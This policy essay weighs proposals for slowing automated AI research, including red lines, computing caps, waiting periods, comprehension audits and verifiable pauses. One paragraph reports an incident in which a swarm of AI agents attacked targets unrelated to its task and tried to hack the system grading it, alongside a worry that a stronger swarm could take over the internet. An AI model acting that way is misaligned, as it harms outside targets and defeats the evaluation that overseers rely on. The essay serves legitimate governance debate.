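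The test would also be open to dispute. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an AI system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main conference. A company could argue that such a paper did not count. An accepted paper might also do nothing to speed up AI progress.

### Do concrete lines drift away from the risk?

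This is the main objection that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) recorded in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* when they asked about "red lines", limits that should prompt a major response from developers or governments. They interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were divided on whether red lines would help. One, a forecaster at a non-profit, argued that making a red line more concrete also makes it "more decoupled" from the danger people worry about, an intelligence explosion. A vague line such as "autonomous self-improvement" stays closer to the risk, but nobody can measure it.

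Later events partly support the objection. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as fast, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. A red line based on staff reports would have been crossed long before progress was ten times as fast.

Another participant mentioned a time horizon of 40 hours and thought reaching it might take five more doublings. Models reached about that level roughly 14 months later, in November 2026. If legislators had started work in September 2025 on a law that used this threshold, and the law had taken two years to come into effect, models would have crossed the threshold ten months before it did.

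Participants also worried that a line drawn too early could hold back useful research and that one drawn too late would be useless. One participant thought AI companies might cross a near-term line and find that it was "not that big of a deal". Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on automated research, and one called for rules that adapt as capabilities change. Reports would help people notice problems sooner, but they wouldn't make a legislature decide faster, and rules that adapt slowly would fail for the same reason as learn-as-we-go regulation. The interviews also took place before Anthropic's speed-up. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so Field and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the field.

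The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on expert discussions, proposes pairing red lines with incident monitoring, so that evidence of real harm could help regulators refine the lines. This suits dangers that cause small incidents before large ones. But faster AI research may cause no incidents at all, so a regulator would also have to revise its triggers whenever new evidence changed its estimates of how much warning it would get or how long it would need to respond.

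Using several indicators only partly solves the problem. A company with all three readings in a tier would have to distort two of them to escape it, but a company with only two readings in the tier would have to distort just one. A trigger based on the pace of progress has a further advantage, because it only has to show whether AI is advancing too fast for rule-makers to keep up, not predict an intelligence explosion. It can still become less accurate if companies tune their models to the index. But a misplaced threshold does less harm if crossing it leads a government to prepare its powers than if it stops research outright.

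## What could replace learn-as-we-go regulation, and what are the objections?

A regulator who stops waiting for evidence of harm needs another basis for restricting a company. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers suggested several.

| Approach | What it restricts | What sets it off | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoints | Training or deploying stronger models without matching safety gains | A model reaches a set level of capability | Government or licensed testers |
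| Computing caps | The share of chips that does capabilities research | AI can do nearly all coding, with small trials sooner | Government, using auditors inside companies |
| Waiting periods | Using the newest models for AI research | A new frontier model finishes training | Government, using auditors inside companies |
| Comprehension audits | Work that nobody responsible can explain | A team fails an audit | Outside auditors and company leaders, perhaps with a regulator above them |
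| Verifiable pause | Frontier development in several countries | Conditions that companies and governments agree on | Not yet settled |

### Capability checkpoints

Anthropic supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thought transparency was enough. He argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, and gave the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example.

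In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also called for slower progress, partly because AI was speeding up its own development. Amodei had also been alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, *L* is a year at most, while a new law takes about two years. His estimate isn't based on measurement, but it explains why he doesn't want to wait for more incidents.

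Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Bodkin and colleagues describe his proposal as one based on capability checkpoints. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the law that Amodei outlined on November 30. If a model crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security, the company could not continue training or deploy it. Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Under SB 53, they might not report internal use for three months.

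Checkpoints shift the burden of proof to the company, which would need evidence of safety before it could continue. Normally, officials need evidence of danger before they tighten a rule. Deciding whether a gain in safety matches a gain in capability is the hard part, because safety has no agreed scale like the capability indexes.

OpenAI's Pachocki bases his case for slowing down on pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Pretraining loss could give different companies' checkpoints a common scale, but the checkpoints would have to come early. He expects transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and at OpenAI's recent rate a company would cross that range in under seven weeks. A two-month safety review that began at 0.70 would therefore finish too late unless training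 stopped during the review.

### Caps on research computation

A government could also limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. Lifland and colleagues set out a plan for this in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They wrote it after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

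Under the plan, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computation to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company normally uses 66% for capabilities research, so the plan would cut that share by a factor of about 13.

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. Auditors with wide access would check how companies used their chips. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, since either could turn serving customers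 into a way to produce training data.

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap. If research output per chip rises in line with software efficiency, 5% of the chips could produce as much research as 66% do today once software is 13 times as efficient. Lifland and colleagues concede that most of the delay from their cap would come while AI is still fairly weak, although they care most about slowing the later stages. They want the government to measure capabilities, including those of internal models, and adjust the shares.

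### Waiting periods

Lifland and colleagues propose an alternative that directly restricts the use of AI to improve AI. A company would have to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finished training before using it for AI research.

This limit becomes stricter as progress speeds up. The models doing research would be nine months behind the newest ones, and if the pace doubled, those nine months would contain as much progress as 18 months used to. The public might also get to use a model before the company's own researchers could, which would give society more time to respond.

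Amodei's version is a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. The table compares these waits for a company that needs three months to build each generation and cannot start until the previous one is available for research.

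| Waiting period | Time between generations | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 4 |
| 14 days | 3.5 months | 3.5 |
| 60 days | 5 months | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 6 months | 2 |
| 9 months | 12 months | 1 |

The real effects would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait. Häggström, a mathematician, calculates that even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, a 14-day wait for each would gain only 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do.

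Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn to do this, but exempting safety work would give companies an incentive to relabel other research as safety work.

### How OpenAI's restrictions worked in practice

OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra provide some evidence of how companies respond to limits. The allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but about 85% of those chips went to other models. Total use therefore fell by only about nine chips for every 100 that Astra-class models had been using.

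The restrictions aimed to contain a risky model, and they did reduce work on it, but they would have done much less to slow research as a whole. A cap on all capabilities research would prevent this shift to other models, because moving chips between models would not change the total. A waiting period would encourage the shift, but researchers would then rely on weaker models, which is the purpose of the rule.

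These figures cover one company over about a week, and OpenAI was not trying to reduce its total research. But they show that a company can impose a large restriction within days when it already has the authority and the technical controls.

### Audits of human understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which don't depend on measuring the pace of progress. An outside auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Without AI help, they must explain how the work is designed, how it behaves and why they made the main decisions. Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it. The auditors do not expect explanations of a model's inner workings that nobody in the field could give.

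If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and the company must pause any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release systems, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams get little notice because the audit is meant to test what they understood when they approved the work, and more notice would give them time to study for it.

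Auditors would not need to examine everything. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the failure rate *f* is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If *f* is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. The number of audits needed depends on the failure rate, not on how much work AI produces, so the cost of auditing need not grow with AI's output.

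But audits that find one failure could still miss the dangerous one. If a company completed 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter, 17 audits would leave 983 unexamined. People can also understand a method well and still misjudge its risks. The audits would be most useful for keeping research from moving faster than people can understand it, which matters because reviewers in open-source projects already leave fewer comments per line of code.

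### A pause that others can check

A pause is simpler to define than a cap, but companies and governments need to trust that others have stopped too. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when tests find dangerous capabilities in one company's model, other developers also pause related work until they meet certain safety thresholds.

Anthropic has called for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, and expects it would take part if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement to do this would have to cover well-funded labs in several countries and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Rivals have verified an arms agreement before, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the methods and trust behind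 such treaties took decades to build.

Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but argues that this would mostly change which company was in front. It has still delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to at least January. Amodei remains opposed to a general halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His claim that a pause is infeasible would weaken if compliance could be verified, which is a reason to fund work on verification before anyone agrees to a pause.

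### Does slow adoption already give regulators time?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take automated research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an index could rise steeply while hospitals, courts and companies changed at their usual speed.

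This challenges the calculation that warning time shrinks to *L*/*s*. Suppose the warning has two parts. At the old pace, AI needs a time *a* to become capable of serious harm, and people then need a time *b* to adopt it widely enough for the harm to occur. Faster research shortens only the first part, so

*L* = *a*/*s* + *b*.

If *a* is one year and *b* is two, warning time stays above two years no matter how fast AI improves, so a government that needed two years to respond could keep learning as it went. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience also protects people from models built abroad, which American caps would not cover.

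For many effects of AI, such as those on jobs or medical practice, this is a good argument for keeping the existing approach. It works less well for cyberattacks, because attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt AI. It also works less well for accidents inside a lab, where the newest models are already in use. In those cases *b* may be close to zero. Slow institutions can also delay defences. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, and that people struggled to fix them fast enough. So regulators need different responses to different dangers, and should work on resilience to all of them.

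### Is RSI too vague to regulate?

Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the concept of recursive self-improvement, and people do use the term very loosely. Amodei points out that it covers everything from AI that makes chip calculations more efficient, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors on their own. Google DeepMind's chief used it for AI that merely helps with research. A law against "recursive self-improvement" might therefore ban ordinary engineering or apply to nothing that exists.

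But the main proposals do not depend on the concept. A waiting period needs a date, a cap needs a share of computation, and an audit needs people who can explain their work. These rules still require a definition of AI research, but inspectors can refine that definition with experience. Lifland and colleagues say that waiting periods have larger effects when progress is fast. Someone who doubts that AI can speed up its own development should expect a waiting period to do fairly little harm, though researchers would lose whatever help the newest models could have given them.

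### Foreign competition

If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones might overtake them. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months. They estimate that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese companies would have fewer American models and methods to copy.

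That gives a rough limit on how long one country can slow down alone. If its lead is *T* and it moves at a fraction *f* of its rival's pace, the lead lasts

*T* / (1 − *f*).

If *T* is one year, a complete halt uses up the lead in one year, and half speed uses it up in two. Either way, the country gains only about a year of extra time.

Lifland and colleagues reply that a year would still be valuable, and that the United States could speed up again if China came close to dominance. They also argue that racing may not protect the lead, because American companies cannot yet stop a state from stealing their models. Companies that improved their security during a slowdown might end up further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation.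 *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much less hopeful about such cooperation than about domestic rules, but notes that AI's reliance on a very specific supply chain for chips gives governments some leverage.

### Concentration of power

A government that can stop a company's research could use that power against companies it dislikes. Lifland and colleagues think this danger is clearest in the system they would ultimately prefer, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. Because the estimates rely on judgement, a company would find it hard to prove that an assessor had treated it unfairly. Their example of a maximum is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. With three companies at that limit for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or about 42%.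 They acknowledge that this is enormously high compared with the one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour for catastrophic failures of aircraft.

Leaving companies alone can concentrate power as well. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* warns that a lab with tight control of an AI workforce could produce more intellectual work than millions of top human experts, and might gain power illegitimately before regulators could respond. The risk of government abuse is still a reason to prefer caps and waiting periods, which leave officials less discretion and apply the same numbers to every company.

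### Commercial interests

The loudest calls for pacing come from companies that profit from AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. According to Parekh, its shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published his November plan. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that METR's staff are not backed by the serious government penalties that make bank supervisors effective.

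US policy has so far relied on AI companies' goodwill. On September 29, six of them signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the instruction to the companies as "police yourselves".

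A company's self-interest does not make its proposal wrong, and some of these rules would hurt the leader most. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that was catching up could use its newest model for research immediately under the same rule. But Karpf's point about penalties is a strong argument against treating voluntary steps as a substitute for law. Anthropic calls its measures experiments, so it can end them when it likes.

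### Powers that switch on and off

Governments could prepare restrictions now without applying them yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. Officials would identify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift resources towards spreading existing AI or making research safer. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the open letter and wants only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's.

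Legislators could pass the powers in advance and let a regulator activate them for six months at a time. Each renewal would require new readings, so the government would have to keep justifying the restriction. Lifland and colleagues recommend preparing with trials in which companies use 5% to 20% of their computation for published safety research. Governments could also choose auditors and negotiate their access before an emergency.

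The rule for lifting restrictions needs as much care as the rule for imposing them. Suppose restrictions apply whenever the measured speed-up is above 2. With a standard error of 0.3, a company whose true speed-up stayed at 1.9 would measure above 2 at about 37% of reviews, so it could move in and out of restrictions by chance. If the regulator lifted restrictions only after a reading below 1.5, they would end by chance at only about 9% of reviews.

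A restriction that works will also lower the measured pace. If a cap reduced a company's pace from 2 to 1.4, a regulator who looked only at the pace would lift the cap, and the company could speed up again. The regulator should therefore also check how well the company's best models do research and whether its safeguards have improved.

Restrictions should end gradually too. Lifland and colleagues warn that after a long international slowdown, companies could have a lot of computation ready to shift to capabilities research, which could cause a very fast acceleration. A regulator could raise a 5% cap to 10% and then 20%, measuring again before each increase.
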